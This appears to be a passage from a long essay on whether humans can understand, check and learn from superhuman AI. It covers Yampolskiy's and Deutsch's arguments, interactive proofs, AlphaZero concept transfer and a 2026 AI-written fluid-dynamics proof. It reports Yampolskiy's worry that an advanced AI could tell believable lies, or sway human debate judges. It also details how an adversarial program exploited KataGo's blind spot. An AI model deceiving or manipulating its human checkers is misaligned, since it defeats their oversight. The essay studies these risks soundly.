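The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge gave the pessimistic view its best-known form in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He called the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence the Singularity, a point at which people would have to discard their existing models of the world. He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He thought science-fiction writers had noticed the problem early. They felt "an opaque wall across the future" because their most careful extrapolations kept leading to something unknowable.

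Vinge distinguished weak superhumanity, which is human-level thought run faster, from strong superhumanity, which differs in kind. They correspond roughly to Bostrom's speed and quality superintelligence. Vinge imagined running a dog's mind at very high speed and asked whether a thousand years of dog life would produce any human insight. He evidently thought it would not, unless someone rewired the dog's mind first.

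Weak superhumanity, meaning a humanlike mind that runs much faster, would produce more reasoning than a person could follow step by step. Vinge imagined a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than its jailers. In one of their days, it would do more than 2,700 years of thinking, so no jailer could retrace that day's reasoning in a lifetime. But a person could have taken each step, and the jailers could examine any part they chose.

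The claim that people couldn't grasp a superintelligence's concepts depends on strong superhumanity, and the dog analogy is weak support for it. Unlike dogs, people can write down what they learn and teach it to their descendants in detail, and in the past thousand years they have produced calculus and genetics with much the same brains as before. There may be another step above humans like the one between dogs and humans, but the analogy assumes it without evidence.

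Vinge himself made some predictions about strongly superhuman minds. He thought they would probably communicate at far higher rates than speech allows, and that they could copy and merge parts of themselves. A participant in an early debate about his essay, collected in *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion*, took a more moderate position. They suggested that posthuman thoughts might be far beyond human imagination, but that people could still draw some simple conclusions about posthuman behaviour, perhaps from general principles of selection and evolution.

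### Concepts that a mind cannot form

Philosophers have a more precise version of the claim about concepts. In his 1989 paper *Can We Solve the Mind—Body Problem?*, Colin McGinn called a type of mind "cognitively closed" to a property or theory if the mind's ways of forming concepts can't lead it to grasp that property or theory. Monkeys, for example, are presumably closed to the property of being an electron. McGinn argued that people are closed to whatever property of the brain explains consciousness. People learn about the brain through perception and about consciousness through introspection, and he thought neither could lead them to the property that connects the two.

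McGinn's argument gives only limited support to fears about superintelligence. He thought the missing theory might be quite simple, and that the obstacle was "not the size of the problem but its type". A large increase in general intelligence therefore wouldn't help. Our descendants could have much larger frontal lobes and still not find the theory, as long as they formed their concepts of the world from perception and introspection. A superintelligence would have an advantage only if it formed concepts in some very different way, and one that had learned its concepts from human writing might well have the same limitation as people.

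McGinn separated problems that no possible mind could solve from problems that only some minds can solve. Armadillos can't do arithmetic and people can, so the second type exists. But this doesn't show which problems, if any, people can't solve. McGinn admitted that a long history of failure was suggestive but "scarcely conclusive". He also mentioned the seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke, who thought the true science of matter would always be beyond us. Modern physics suggests Locke was wrong.

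In *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, Vlerick and Boudry (2017) object that McGinn confuses having a true theory with having an intuitive grasp of it. A person can fully grasp a false theory, such as Ptolemy's astronomy, in which the sun goes round the earth. People could also have a true theory that never makes intuitive sense to them. Quantum mechanics is a plausible example, because physicists use it to make very accurate predictions but still disagree about what it describes.

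A superintelligence might likewise give people a theory that they could state, test and use without ever finding it intuitive. That would be disappointing, but much less serious than having no access to the theory at all. Vlerick and Boudry's distinction means that bafflement alone is poor evidence that people can't represent every true theory, though the distinction doesn't prove that they can.

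Some unfamiliar concepts may simply lack names. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) argues that people need new words for the concepts inside AI systems, because familiar words such as "safety" and "sentiment" may not match them. People can learn such concepts. The paper cites researchers who found new chess concepts in AlphaZero and taught them to grandmasters.

### Yampolskiy's impossibility arguments

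Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, tried to prove that some of a superintelligence's decisions must be beyond us. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, defined two limits:

- **Unexplainability:** for some decisions, nobody can provide an explanation that is both 100 percent accurate and comprehensible.
- **Incomprehensibility:** for some decisions, no human can completely understand any 100 percent accurate explanation.

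Few explanations of human decisions would meet these standards. Both definitions also refer only to "certain decisions", so they could fit a system whose decisions people nearly always understood.

Yampolskiy's main example is a program that uses a hundred facts about an applicant to approve or refuse a mortgage. A complete list of the facts and their weights would mean nothing to the applicant. A shorter explanation could give just the two most important facts, but it would leave out the other 98, which also contributed and without which the decision might have been different. Yampolskiy concludes that the explanation must be either useless or inaccurate.

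But an explanation can leave things out without being wrong. Suppose a loan applicant needs 50 points, gets 70 for income and savings, and could lose at most 15 for the other 98 facts. "Your income and savings were high enough" is then an accurate reason for the approval. The lender could also tell a rejected applicant that earning £3,000 more would have changed the result, and anyone could confirm this by running the program again with the higher income. Yampolskiy's dilemma is real when a decision depends on many small contributions and no short list of them would have been enough to settle it.

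The example also shows that a system doesn't have to be general to be hard to explain. Yampolskiy says that narrow systems, such as those that play noughts and crosses, are explainable and comprehensible. That is true of noughts and crosses because the game is tiny. But a mortgage program is just as narrow, and a neural network that only reads X-rays could have millions of weights. So choosing specialised systems over general ones doesn't guarantee that people will understand them.

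Yampolskiy compares explaining a decision to compressing a computer file without losing information. There are 2^N strings of N bits but only 2^N − 1 shorter strings, counting the empty one, so no method can give every string its own shorter description. For N = 3, there are 8 strings and 4 + 2 + 1 = 7 shorter ones. Fewer than one string in 1,000 can be shortened by 11 bits or more. Yampolskiy treats each decision, along with the model and data behind it, as a number written in bits, and concludes that some decisions have no exact explanation shorter than the full record.

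The mathematics is correct, but it covers all possible strings, and a superintelligence's decisions may not be typical of them. The first billion digits of pi look random, yet a short program can produce them all. Yampolskiy's argument also applies only to explanations that reproduce every detail, and by that standard even a balloon full of air would be incomprehensible. Nobody could list the positions of the roughly 25 billion trillion molecules in a litre of air, but physicists need only temperature and pressure to explain why a balloon expands when it warms up.

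Yampolskiy considers an AI that makes only decisions it can explain, and objects that these wouldn't always be the best decisions. He is right, but how much this matters depends on the task. A bank might accept slightly worse lending decisions if it could explain them to its customers, while a chess engine's designer probably wouldn't give up any playing strength for explanations.

Yampolskiy argues that people would fail to comprehend some of a superintelligence's explanations, just as weaker machines fail to recognise some patterns. Computer scientists rank abstract machines by the patterns they can recognise. A finite automaton has a fixed number of internal states and no other memory, so it can't check whether brackets match in arbitrarily long strings. A machine with 100 states must be in the same state after two different numbers of opening brackets between 0 and 100, and from then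 on it can't tell the two cases apart. A pushdown automaton adds a simple kind of memory, which solves the bracket problem but not some harder ones. A Turing machine has unlimited memory and can recognise everything the weaker machines can, and more.

The analogy depends on treating people as limited machines and a superintelligence as an unlimited one. Every real computer has finite memory, so strictly speaking it is a very large finite automaton. Theorists usually ignore that limit, but then they should also ignore it for a person with plenty of paper, which makes both the computer and the person Turing machines. Alan Turing based his machine on a person calculating by hand.

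Yampolskiy largely accepts this. He says people might belong to the same class as a superintelligence if they had infinite time, but would fail in practice. The remaining difference is one of degree, but it is huge. If a computer performs 10^15 steps in a second, a person doing one step a second would need more than 30 million years to retrace them.

**The IQ barrier.** Yampolskiy also predicts that people couldn't understand any concept that requires an IQ above 250, since nobody has ever scored that high. But IQ ranks people against each other. On most tests the average is 100 and the standard deviation is 15, so 250 is ten standard deviations above average. If scores follow a normal distribution, about one person in 10^23 would reach it, and only around 10^11 people have ever lived. The absence of such a score therefore follows from how the scale works, and doesn't show where ideas become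 too hard for humans.

Yampolskiy argues that harder subjects need more ability, citing average scores on the quantitative part of the GRE, an American test for graduate applicants. The average is 163 for students applying in the mathematical sciences and 148 for those applying in history. These scores reflect who applies for each subject, which is weak evidence about who could learn it. Ideas also become easier to learn once people find better ways to teach them. Calculus was once at the frontier of mathematics, and teenagers now learn it at school. Yampolskiy himself says that understanding an algorithm takes less intelligence than inventing it. Still, people clearly differ in what they can learn in a reasonable time, and it would be surprising if the cleverest humans were just clever enough to learn everything.

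Yampolskiy thinks an explanation should ideally prove that a decision was right. A chess program might justify sacrificing its queen by showing that this forces checkmate in 12 moves. If the opponent always has only one legal reply, the proof is a single line of play. If there are always three, the proof has 3^11, or 177,147, lines. A person couldn't read them all in an evening, though a strong player might quickly see that the king has nowhere to go. Yampolskiy is right that some proofs are too long for anyone to survey, which supports the claim that people couldn't follow all of a superintelligence's reasoning.

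His appeal to Gödel's first incompleteness theorem is less convincing. Gödel proved that any consistent formal system capable of basic arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Yampolskiy maps decisions onto mathematical statements and concludes that some decisions have no explanation. But a superintelligence working in such a system couldn't prove those statements either. To reach the corresponding decisions, it must have relied on something else, such as evidence or a stronger assumption, and it could tell people what that was. Yampolskiy acknowledges that the mapping might not preserve a decision's meaning.

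*On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) quotes a distinction from Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers on AI risk. "Impossible" can mean that someone has a mathematical proof, given stated assumptions, or that "I can't see any way to do that." The counting argument shows impossibility in the first sense, but for a standard of explanation that people rarely use. The arguments from IQ and from automata are closer to the second sense.

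### Can people explain everything that can be explained?

The physicist David Deutsch takes almost the opposite view to Yampolskiy, arguing that people can in principle explain anything that can be explained. *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism* quotes him as saying that "there can be only one type of person: universal explainers". It traces the idea to the Church-Turing thesis, which holds that a Turing machine can carry out any step-by-step calculation. On this view, a superintelligence would have more speed and memory than people but no fundamentally different ability. People could make up the difference with computers, as they have long done with pencil and paper.

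The obvious problem is that people have limited time and memory, which was also the problem with Hassabis's similar claim about brains. When writing about computers, Deutsch himself used "universality" only for machines that don't need impractically large resources. By that standard, a person who needs 30 million years to retrace a calculation isn't universal.

Calculating something is also different from understanding it. A patient person with a rulebook could carry out every step of a program that translates Hungarian into Finnish and still not know a word of either language. If a computer carried out most of the steps, the person might understand even less.

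The claim also depends on who counts as "people". A review of Deutsch's book *The Beginning of Infinity* on the website Fourmilab lists scientific instruments and computers among the tools that could help people explain everything, then adds "perhaps our own intellectually transcendent descendents". If those descendants find the explanations, Deutsch could be right and people alive today would still not understand them.

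Deutsch and Vinge disagree about whether there is a threshold above the human one. If Deutsch is right, every superintelligence is only weakly superhuman, so people could learn any of its concepts given enough time. They still wouldn't have time to follow all of its reasoning.

### Predicting the winner but not the moves

Yudkowsky has pointed out that people can often predict what a stronger player will achieve without predicting how. A chess novice can be very confident of losing to a grandmaster, but can't always guess the grandmaster's next move. A novice who could would be as strong as the grandmaster, because they could play the same moves.

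Chess ratings quantify that confidence without using any information about the moves. If one player's Elo rating is d points higher than another's, the stronger player's expected score is 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)), where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. With a lead of 800 points, the expected score is about 0.99 per game.

This works because everyone knows both players are trying to win. If people didn't know a superintelligence's goals, they could predict only that it would probably get what it wanted, which would be little comfort. Knowing its goals would therefore be more useful for prediction than knowing its plans.

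Unpredictability also doesn't always come from superior intelligence. Radioactive atoms, for example, decay unpredictably but have no intelligence. Vlerick and Boudry note that some natural processes may be truly random, in which case even a godlike mind couldn't predict their outcomes with certainty.

### Checking an answer without finding it

In 1644 the French friar Marin Mersenne listed 2^67 − 1, which is 147,573,952,589,676,412,927, as a prime number. Édouard Lucas proved in 1876 that it isn't prime, but his method didn't reveal its factors. In 1903 the American mathematician Frank Nelson Cole presented them:

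193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287

Cole reportedly said that the search had taken him "three years of Sundays". Trying every prime in order would mean testing more than 10 million of them before reaching the smaller factor. Any factor must be one more than a multiple of 134, but this shortcut still leaves more than 1.4 million numbers to consider. Checking the answer takes only 108 single-digit multiplications and some adding up, so anyone who knows long multiplication can do it in an hour or less and be certain that Cole was right, even if they couldn't have followed his search.

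Many useful problems have solutions that are easier to check than to find, such as designing a timetable with no clashes or finding a delivery route below a certain length. In mathematics, a program such as Lean can check every step of a proof written in its formal language, even if no person has read the proof. The difference between checking and understanding began to matter in practice in 2026, when OpenAI announced an AI-written proof about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe moving fluids.

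Other claims are much harder to check. Nobody knows a short way to confirm that White can force a win from the opening position in chess, if that is true. A company that says its new drug will cause no harm over twenty years can't offer proof that is as quick to check as Cole's factors, and patients may have to wait the twenty years to find out. How easily people can check a system's work therefore depends a great deal on the field, so a system that factors numbers requires much less trust than an equally specialised one that recommends drugs.

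A check also covers only what people chose to test. Engineers might confirm that an AI-designed bridge will carry the required load but not notice that it would collapse in a high wind.

### Interactive proofs

A checker can do more by asking questions. Suppose a colour-blind person has a red ball and a green ball that look the same to them, and a friend says the colours differ. The colour-blind person hides the balls, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks whether they were swapped. A friend who can see the colours will always be right, while one who is bluffing has a 50 percent chance each time, or about one chance in a million of being right 20 times in a row. After 20 correct answers, the colour-blind person can be almost certain that the balls are different without learning what red looks like.

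In an interactive proof, a checker with limited ability questions a much more powerful "prover" that may be lying. In 1990 Adi Shamir, building on work by Carsten Lund and colleagues, proved that such a checker can verify any answer that a computer could find using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. This holds even if finding the answer would take an astronomically long time.

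The method turns the claim into a statement about polynomials, which are expressions such as x³ + 2x. The checker then asks for their values at random points. Two different polynomials of degree 100 can't agree at more than 100 points. If the checker picks a point at random from a billion possibilities, a false polynomial has at most a one in 10 million chance of matching the true one there. The method repeats such tests until the remaining calculation is small enough for the checker to do alone.

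The guarantee holds against any prover, however clever or dishonest. This partly answers another of Yampolskiy's concerns, that an advanced AI could tell people believable lies tailored to their weaknesses. But somebody must first state the claim in exact mathematical terms, which is rarely possible in politics or medicine. The checker has to follow the procedure correctly and ask questions that the prover can't foresee. An honest prover may also need far more computing power than any real machine has, in which case even a superintelligence couldn't answer the questions.

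In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a similar approach for questions that nobody can formalise. Two AI systems would argue for different answers, and a person would judge the debate. Yampolskiy was surprised that anyone would make users the targets of competing explanations from AIs. His concern seems reasonable, because the mathematical guarantee assumes a checker who judges the last small step correctly, and a human judge might be swayed by the more persuasive AI.

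### The abstraction barrier

Vinge and Yampolskiy both expected advanced AI to go beyond what people can think. Genewein and colleagues describe the opposite possibility, an "abstraction barrier" that prevents AI systems that learn mainly from human writing from getting past the concepts in that writing. The idea comes from their co-author Alexander Lerchner, who argues that computation alone can't discover new basic concepts because someone who experiences the world must first connect it to symbols. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) reports a related criticism from Lerchner, that computational systems often presuppose the abstractions they are supposed to generate.

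To illustrate the hypothesis, Genewein and colleagues imagine a modern AI model trained on as much text as today's models, but with the text limited to what people knew before Newton. They think it highly unlikely that such a model could work out general relativity, because it would lack concepts such as calculus and universal gravitation. They suggest that the rapid rise in AI test scores may show that models are mastering existing human knowledge, and may be little evidence of whether they can go beyond it.

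This is a thought experiment, and its result is a guess. It also sets a very high standard, since no person in 1650 could have worked out general relativity either. That took more than two centuries of new mathematics, instruments and measurements by many people. A fairer test would be whether the model could take the next step, as Newton did, if it had the same books and observations he had.

AI systems may also be able to get past this barrier by learning from the results of their own actions, as AlphaZero did by playing against itself. Genewein and colleagues note that this kind of training already plays a major role in language models. Today's models therefore depend less on human text than the hypothesis assumes. Even if no single system got past human concepts, a large group of them might still outperform people through numbers and speed.

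If the barrier holds, a superintelligence would be close to Vinge's weakly superhuman mind. It would have great speed and memory but would use ideas that people already have or could easily learn. People still couldn't read all of its reasoning, but they could understand its concepts. However, a model may write in ordinary English while using different concepts internally. Genewein and colleagues cite Neil Lawrence's argument that people need broad abstractions because they can exchange information only slowly. Machines exchange it much faster, so they may form very different abstractions or none at all.

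A system that got past the barrier by forming concepts directly from sensor data would be more likely to baffle people. But Genewein and colleagues point out that it would have to test those concepts against the physical world, and that thinking faster would not speed up chemical reactions or the processes in living organisms. People could use the same experiments to check its predictions, even before they learned the concepts behind them.

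## Experiments with superhuman game-playing systems

Programs have outplayed the best humans at chess for more than twenty years and at Go for about ten. Games are therefore good for testing whether people can learn from a superhuman system, and whether the system still wins against an opponent that looks for its weaknesses.

Grandmasters seem to have learned some of AlphaZero's ideas from examples alone, and professional Go players have improved since they began studying with AI, although neither finding is conclusive. Superhuman programs can still lose to much weaker opponents. In 2022, researchers built a program to attack a Go program far stronger than any human. The attacking program won nearly all of their games, even though a beginner can beat it.

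### Teaching AlphaZero's chess to grandmasters

*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* recovered many human chess concepts from AlphaZero's neural network, although AlphaZero was trained without human games. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for chess knowledge that AlphaZero had and people lacked, and tried to teach it to people.

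When AlphaZero evaluates a position, each layer of its network produces a long list of numbers, called activations. One of the layers the researchers studied produces 16,384 activations. They represented a concept as a list of weights, v, with one for each activation. Multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results gives a score for how strongly the concept is present.

To find the weights, they used AlphaZero's search, which explores many continuations before each move. They compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with worse lines from the same search, and looked for the smallest weights that satisfied:

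v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t) at every step t

Here z⁺(t) and z⁻(t) are the activations after t moves of the preferred line and the worse one. Suppose there were only two activations, with values of (3, 1) in the preferred line and (1, 1) in the other. Weights of (1, 0) would separate the lines, giving weighted sums of 3 and 1, and would ignore the second activation. Keeping the weights small leaves most of them at zero, which removes irrelevant detail. Reversing the inequality finds concepts that AlphaZero avoided, such as the loss of a piece.

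This produced many candidates, including familiar ideas and patterns that applied to only one position. Schut and colleagues filtered them in two ways:

- **Can another player learn it?** They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20 percent of a concept's example positions. They trained it on some of the examples and tested it on others. It learned these concepts faster from the examples than from random positions in AlphaZero's games, so it was probably learning something specific. This stage eliminated 97.6 percent of the candidates.
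- **Is it new?** They ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through the network, and checked which set of activations could better reconstruct the concept. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games consistently did better, which eliminated 27.1 percent of the remainder.

Of every 1,000 candidates, about 17 would pass both filters. A concept counts as "new" if it fits AlphaZero's games better than human games, even if a grandmaster has already thought of it.

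One surviving concept involves a strange bishop move. The grandmaster in the study put the bishop on e3, a natural central square. AlphaZero moved it further, to g5, where a black pawn could attack it, and then retreated it to e3. The detour's only effect is to draw Black's pawn forward one square, to h6, which weakens Black's king. White can then give up the queen for a knight and a bishop a few moves later and still have the better game, whereas the same sacrifice would lose with the pawn still on h7.

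Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part. Each first tried to solve a set of puzzles based on three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Before | After | Change (percentage points) |
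|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |
| All | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | +22 |

Schut and colleagues give the fourth player's gain as 6 points, which would be right for 7 out of 16. They also report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small, because scores rose on eight concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two, and changes this mixed imply a standard error of at least 0.3. The improvement is still unlikely to be pure luck. If the teaching did nothing and every puzzle were independent, a gap as large as the one between the two totals would occur only about 2 or 3 percent of the time.

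The lack of a control group is a bigger problem. The players may have noticed that the answers tended to be odd and started looking for odd moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but think it less likely with players who search for non-obvious ideas all the time. The researchers tested the effect of studying random AlphaZero positions on the earlier version of AlphaZero, but not on a second group of grandmasters, so we can't tell how much of the players' gain came from the concepts. The study also measured puzzle answers, and better puzzle answers may not lead to better tournament results.

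Still, this is the best direct evidence that people can learn from a superhuman system's internal concepts, and it suggests that they can do so without putting the concepts into words. The grandmasters learned from examples alone, and Schut and colleagues warn that their descriptions may not fully capture the concepts.

### Human Go after AlphaGo

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19 by 19 grid, and the one who controls more of the board at the end wins. In the second game of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, AlphaGo surprised observers with "move 37". According to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, AlphaGo estimated the chance of a human playing that move at 1 in 10,000.

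Researchers are still trying to explain move 37. *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (2026) compares it with the three alternatives ranked highest by KataGo, a free program that many professionals study with. The paper identifies three properties of the board that hold after move 37 but not after the alternatives. These properties may not be what makes the move good, but they give players something specific to look for.

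The gap between Go programs and the best human players is very large. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* reports that no human has achieved an Elo rating above 3,900, while AlphaGo Zero, AlphaGo's successor, reached 5,185. By the Elo formula, a player rated 3,900 would score about one point in 1,600 games against it.

Professionals soon began to study with such programs. The same paper cites Shin and colleagues, who found that humans played better moves and innovated much more in the opening from 2018 to 2021. They examined more than 5.8 million moves that professionals had played since 1950. For each one, they used a superhuman program to compare the player's chance of winning after the actual move with the chance after the program's choice. If the program's move would have left a 55 percent chance and the human's left 52 percent, the human's move was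 three percentage points worse.

Professionals made significantly better decisions after superhuman programs appeared. They also more often played moves that nobody had played before in the same situation, and these moves became associated with better decisions. Shin and colleagues concluded that AI may have led players to abandon traditional strategies and explore.

A comparison of play before and after 2016 can't show on its own that AI caused the improvement, because online play or better coaching might have had an effect at the same time. The choice of judge also matters, because a player who memorises the openings a program plays most often will score well with a similar program, whether or not they understand the moves. Copying does seem to explain some of the improvement. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports that human moves have matched those of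 an AlphaGo Zero-like program much more often since 2017, when the public gained access to one. But copying a much stronger player is usually a good way to improve, so the higher scores probably do reflect better play.

*AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) uses KataGo to measure the "tension" in a position instead of the quality of each move. The results barely changed when KataGo searched ten times as much, so the measure doesn't depend heavily on the program's settings, though it still depends on how KataGo evaluates the board.

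A natural experiment provides better evidence that the new programs caused the improvement. According to the review *Computers and chess masters*, another study by Shin and colleagues found that Go players in the Korean army who had no access to the programs didn't improve significantly, while their peers with access did. This makes a general rise in standards a less likely explanation. But military service could have held the soldiers back in other ways, such as by leaving less time for practice.

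The review also describes work by Choi and colleagues, who found that the quality of decisions was fairly stable until a free AI program came out in early 2017. It then rose by more than half a percentage point within a year, and levelled off at a gain of about two points in less than two years. Younger players improved considerably more than older ones. The timing fits the idea that people were learning from the software. They remain far below the programs, and the plateau suggests that they soon absorbed what they could easily use.

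### Beating KataGo without playing well

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested the superiority of Go programs by training an attacker against KataGo, then the strongest public one. KataGo had learned by playing against itself. The attacker instead played repeatedly against fixed copies of KataGo and learned only from its own moves, so that it would exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. When the attacker searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict the replies. It could run that network on any position but had no access to its weights.

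An untrained network would lose every game to a strong opponent and have little to learn from. The attacker therefore began by playing against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it started winning.

The first attacker won through something close to a technicality. It secured one corner and left scattered stones in KataGo's much larger area. KataGo, playing without search, passed too soon. The attacker then passed as well, which ends a game of Go. Under the computer rules in use, its scattered stones kept KataGo's area from counting, though human players would normally agree to remove such stones. The attacker won 99.9 percent of its games, but it lost all 1,000 games played after the team stopped KataGo from passing early.

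They then trained a second attacker against the corrected program, and this one exposed a real weakness. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The attacker starts with a small group that looks dead, and KataGo surrounds it with a ring of stones. The attacker slowly encloses the ring from outside and captures it, which usually decides the game.

KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 percent for most of such a game, often until one move before the capture. In one game the team analysed, KataGo could have saved the ring as late as move 189, with a move that a player with only a few months' experience might have found. David Wu, KataGo's creator, suggested that programs like his have difficulty evaluating ring-shaped groups, which are very rare in normal play.

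More search helped KataGo, but not enough. A "visit" is one step of its search, and Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is superhuman above about 128 visits per move. These results are for the ordinary version of KataGo, without the rule against early passing:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
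| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

A search of ten million visits takes more than an hour per move on a good home computer. The attacker needed only 600 visits per move, and its training used about 14 percent as much computing as KataGo's.

The attacker is bad at Go. It lost to a novice on the team and ranked at about beginner level after more than 2,300 games on a public server. Elo ratings assume that a player who beats strong opponents will also beat weak ones, and the attacker violates that assumption. KataGo with 512 visits has an estimated rating more than 600 points above the top human's. The attacker wins 97 percent of its games against an even stronger version, so the Elo formula would put it more than 1,200 points above the top human. KataGo is therefore superhuman against opponents who are trying to play good Go, as nearly all are, but its rating doesn't measure how well it plays against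 others.

Kellin Pelrine, who copied the attack, was a member of the team and an expert player, though accounts of this work sometimes suggest that any amateur can now beat a superhuman program. He learned the method from the attacker's game records and, without a computer's help, won 14 of 15 games against the top-ranked KataGo bot on the server. He also won after giving the bot nine free stones at the start, a lead with which a human professional would beat practically anyone. Other people have since used the method against several other leading programs.

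A person can copy the attack because it is a general plan rather than an exact sequence of moves. It still takes skill, because the human has to enclose the ring before KataGo responds while holding enough of the rest of the board for the capture to win the game. The attacking program won only 6.1 percent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. Pelrine beat Leela Zero as well, perhaps because he understood the idea and could adapt it.

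### Attempts to repair the weakness

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08 percent of its training games from positions where the ring attack was already under way. By May 2023, the original attacker couldn't win any of 50 games against a new KataGo network using only 32 visits per move. After Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further against the improved networks, it won 47 percent of 400 games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move and 17.5 percent of 40 games when it used 100,000. The attacker still won by capturing rings, though in a slightly different way.

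*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested later networks that had received more than twice as much of this special training. A new attacker still won 56 percent of its games against the network from May 2024, at 65,536 visits per move. A human expert could reproduce these attacks too.

Extra search has similar limits. Wang and colleagues took ten positions in which KataGo had made a losing mistake against an earlier, weaker attacker. With 500,000 search visits, KataGo found a winning move in eight of them. But in five positions from games that the full-strength attacker had won, KataGo still chose a losing move after a billion visits.

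Each of these defences made the known attack less effective and a new one harder to develop. Wang and colleagues think that much more training of this kind might eventually make attacks impractical to find. But the developers were teaching KataGo to handle particular examples, and the attacker kept finding new versions of the same attack.

### Why games are a special case

Both kinds of experiment relied on things that few other fields have. Schut and colleagues could mark a grandmaster's answer instantly, because AlphaZero's choice is a very good guide to the best move. Medicine has no comparable guide, so if a medical system had a concept that no doctor shared, researchers might need years to find out whether it was correct. The grandmasters were also among the best chess players in history, and they still missed more than half of the final puzzles. An average doctor might learn less from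 a medical system, though useful medical concepts could also be simpler than AlphaZero's.

It's harder to say whether the weakness in KataGo generalises. Wang and colleagues chose KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. It was far better than any human and had learned by playing against an opponent that was always trying to win. By that reasoning, systems in other fields should be easier to defeat. But they also accept that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. A single stone can decide whether a huge group is captured, and the attacker could practise for about a million games against versions of KataGo that never learned from their losses.

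How much a blind spot matters also depends on whether anyone is trying to make the system fail. People who commit insurance fraud have a strong motive to look for blind spots in a program that detects it, while a program that reads mammograms mostly has no such opponents. The mammogram program could still encounter a rare case that its training didn't cover, and its developers might not notice the error for a long time. Many professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited its problem with rings before they did, even though both players can see every mistake on the board.

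## Mathematical proofs written by AI in 2026

In 2026, AI systems solved mathematical problems that leading experts had tried and failed to solve. The best-known result, OpenAI's proof about the Navier-Stokes equations, is probably correct. Mathematicians learned very little from it at first, but by November two of them had rewritten the argument at length. The proof seems to have been hard to understand mainly because of bad writing and haste, not because people can't grasp its ideas.

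### A fluid that reaches infinite speed

The Navier-Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid, and engineers use them to forecast the weather and design aircraft wings. According to Hindustan Times' *For 90 years, nobody could prove fluid equations always work*, Jean Leray proved in 1934 that a smooth flow stays smooth for at least a short time. Nobody could prove that it stays smooth forever. The alternative is a "blow-up", in which part of the fluid in the equations reaches infinite speed at a definite moment. Real water can't do that, so a blow-up would mean the equations had stopped describing it. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made the question of whether flows always stay smooth one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million.

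On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that about 10,000 AI agents had found a blow-up. It published a 166-page manuscript and a version of the proof in Lean. *Self-similar swirl between contracting porous walls* (2026) states that, for any viscosity above zero, some smooth force acting in a limited region for a limited time can start a fluid moving from rest and make its top speed grow without bound as time approaches 1. The fluid's total energy stays finite.

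OpenAI's theorem addresses the alternatives in the Clay Institute's problem statement that allow a smooth force. Howlett calls this "a controversial loophole" in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*. The theorem doesn't settle whether a fluid can blow up without such a force, which is what many people wanted to know. The Free Press Journal mistakenly reported that the prize is only for this unforced version.

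Later in September, Constantin, Ignatova and Vicol (2026) proved in *Regularity of asymptotically axisymmetric solutions to the 3D Navier-Stokes equations* that a flow with two of the main features of OpenAI's flow can't blow up if the force is zero near the critical point or is analytic (roughly, its values in any small region determine it everywhere). Proving blow-up without a force will therefore require a flow that lacks at least one of those features, which is more than a small change to OpenAI's proof.

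### How the proof works

The clearest description comes from two mathematicians at Fudan University in Shanghai. Lei and Ren (2026), in *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I*, explain the collapsing flow at the centre of the proof, and Lei and Ren (2026), in *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II*, explain the corrections that it needs. In outline, the argument has four steps:

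1. Design a swirling flow that shrinks towards a point and speeds up. Each time the remaining time falls to a hundredth of its previous value, the top speed rises roughly tenfold.
2. Work out how far this flow is from satisfying the equations. In a ring around the core, it lacks some of the transfer of momentum that the equations require.
3. Add small, rapid oscillations, called pulses, to supply it. A pulse's velocity averages out to about zero, but the momentum it carries depends on products of velocities, which don't. In the same way, a cosine wave has an average of 0 and its square has an average of 1/2.
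4. Correct the smaller errors that the pulses introduce, then the errors left by those corrections, and so on. What remains shrinks faster than any power of the core's size.

OpenAI's system built a flow that blows up and then calculated the force needed to make the equations balance. It didn't start with a natural force, such as wind on water, and show that it causes a blow-up. The method it used is legitimate mathematics, but the theorem gives engineers no reason to expect a blow-up in a pipe.

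### What a Lean check establishes

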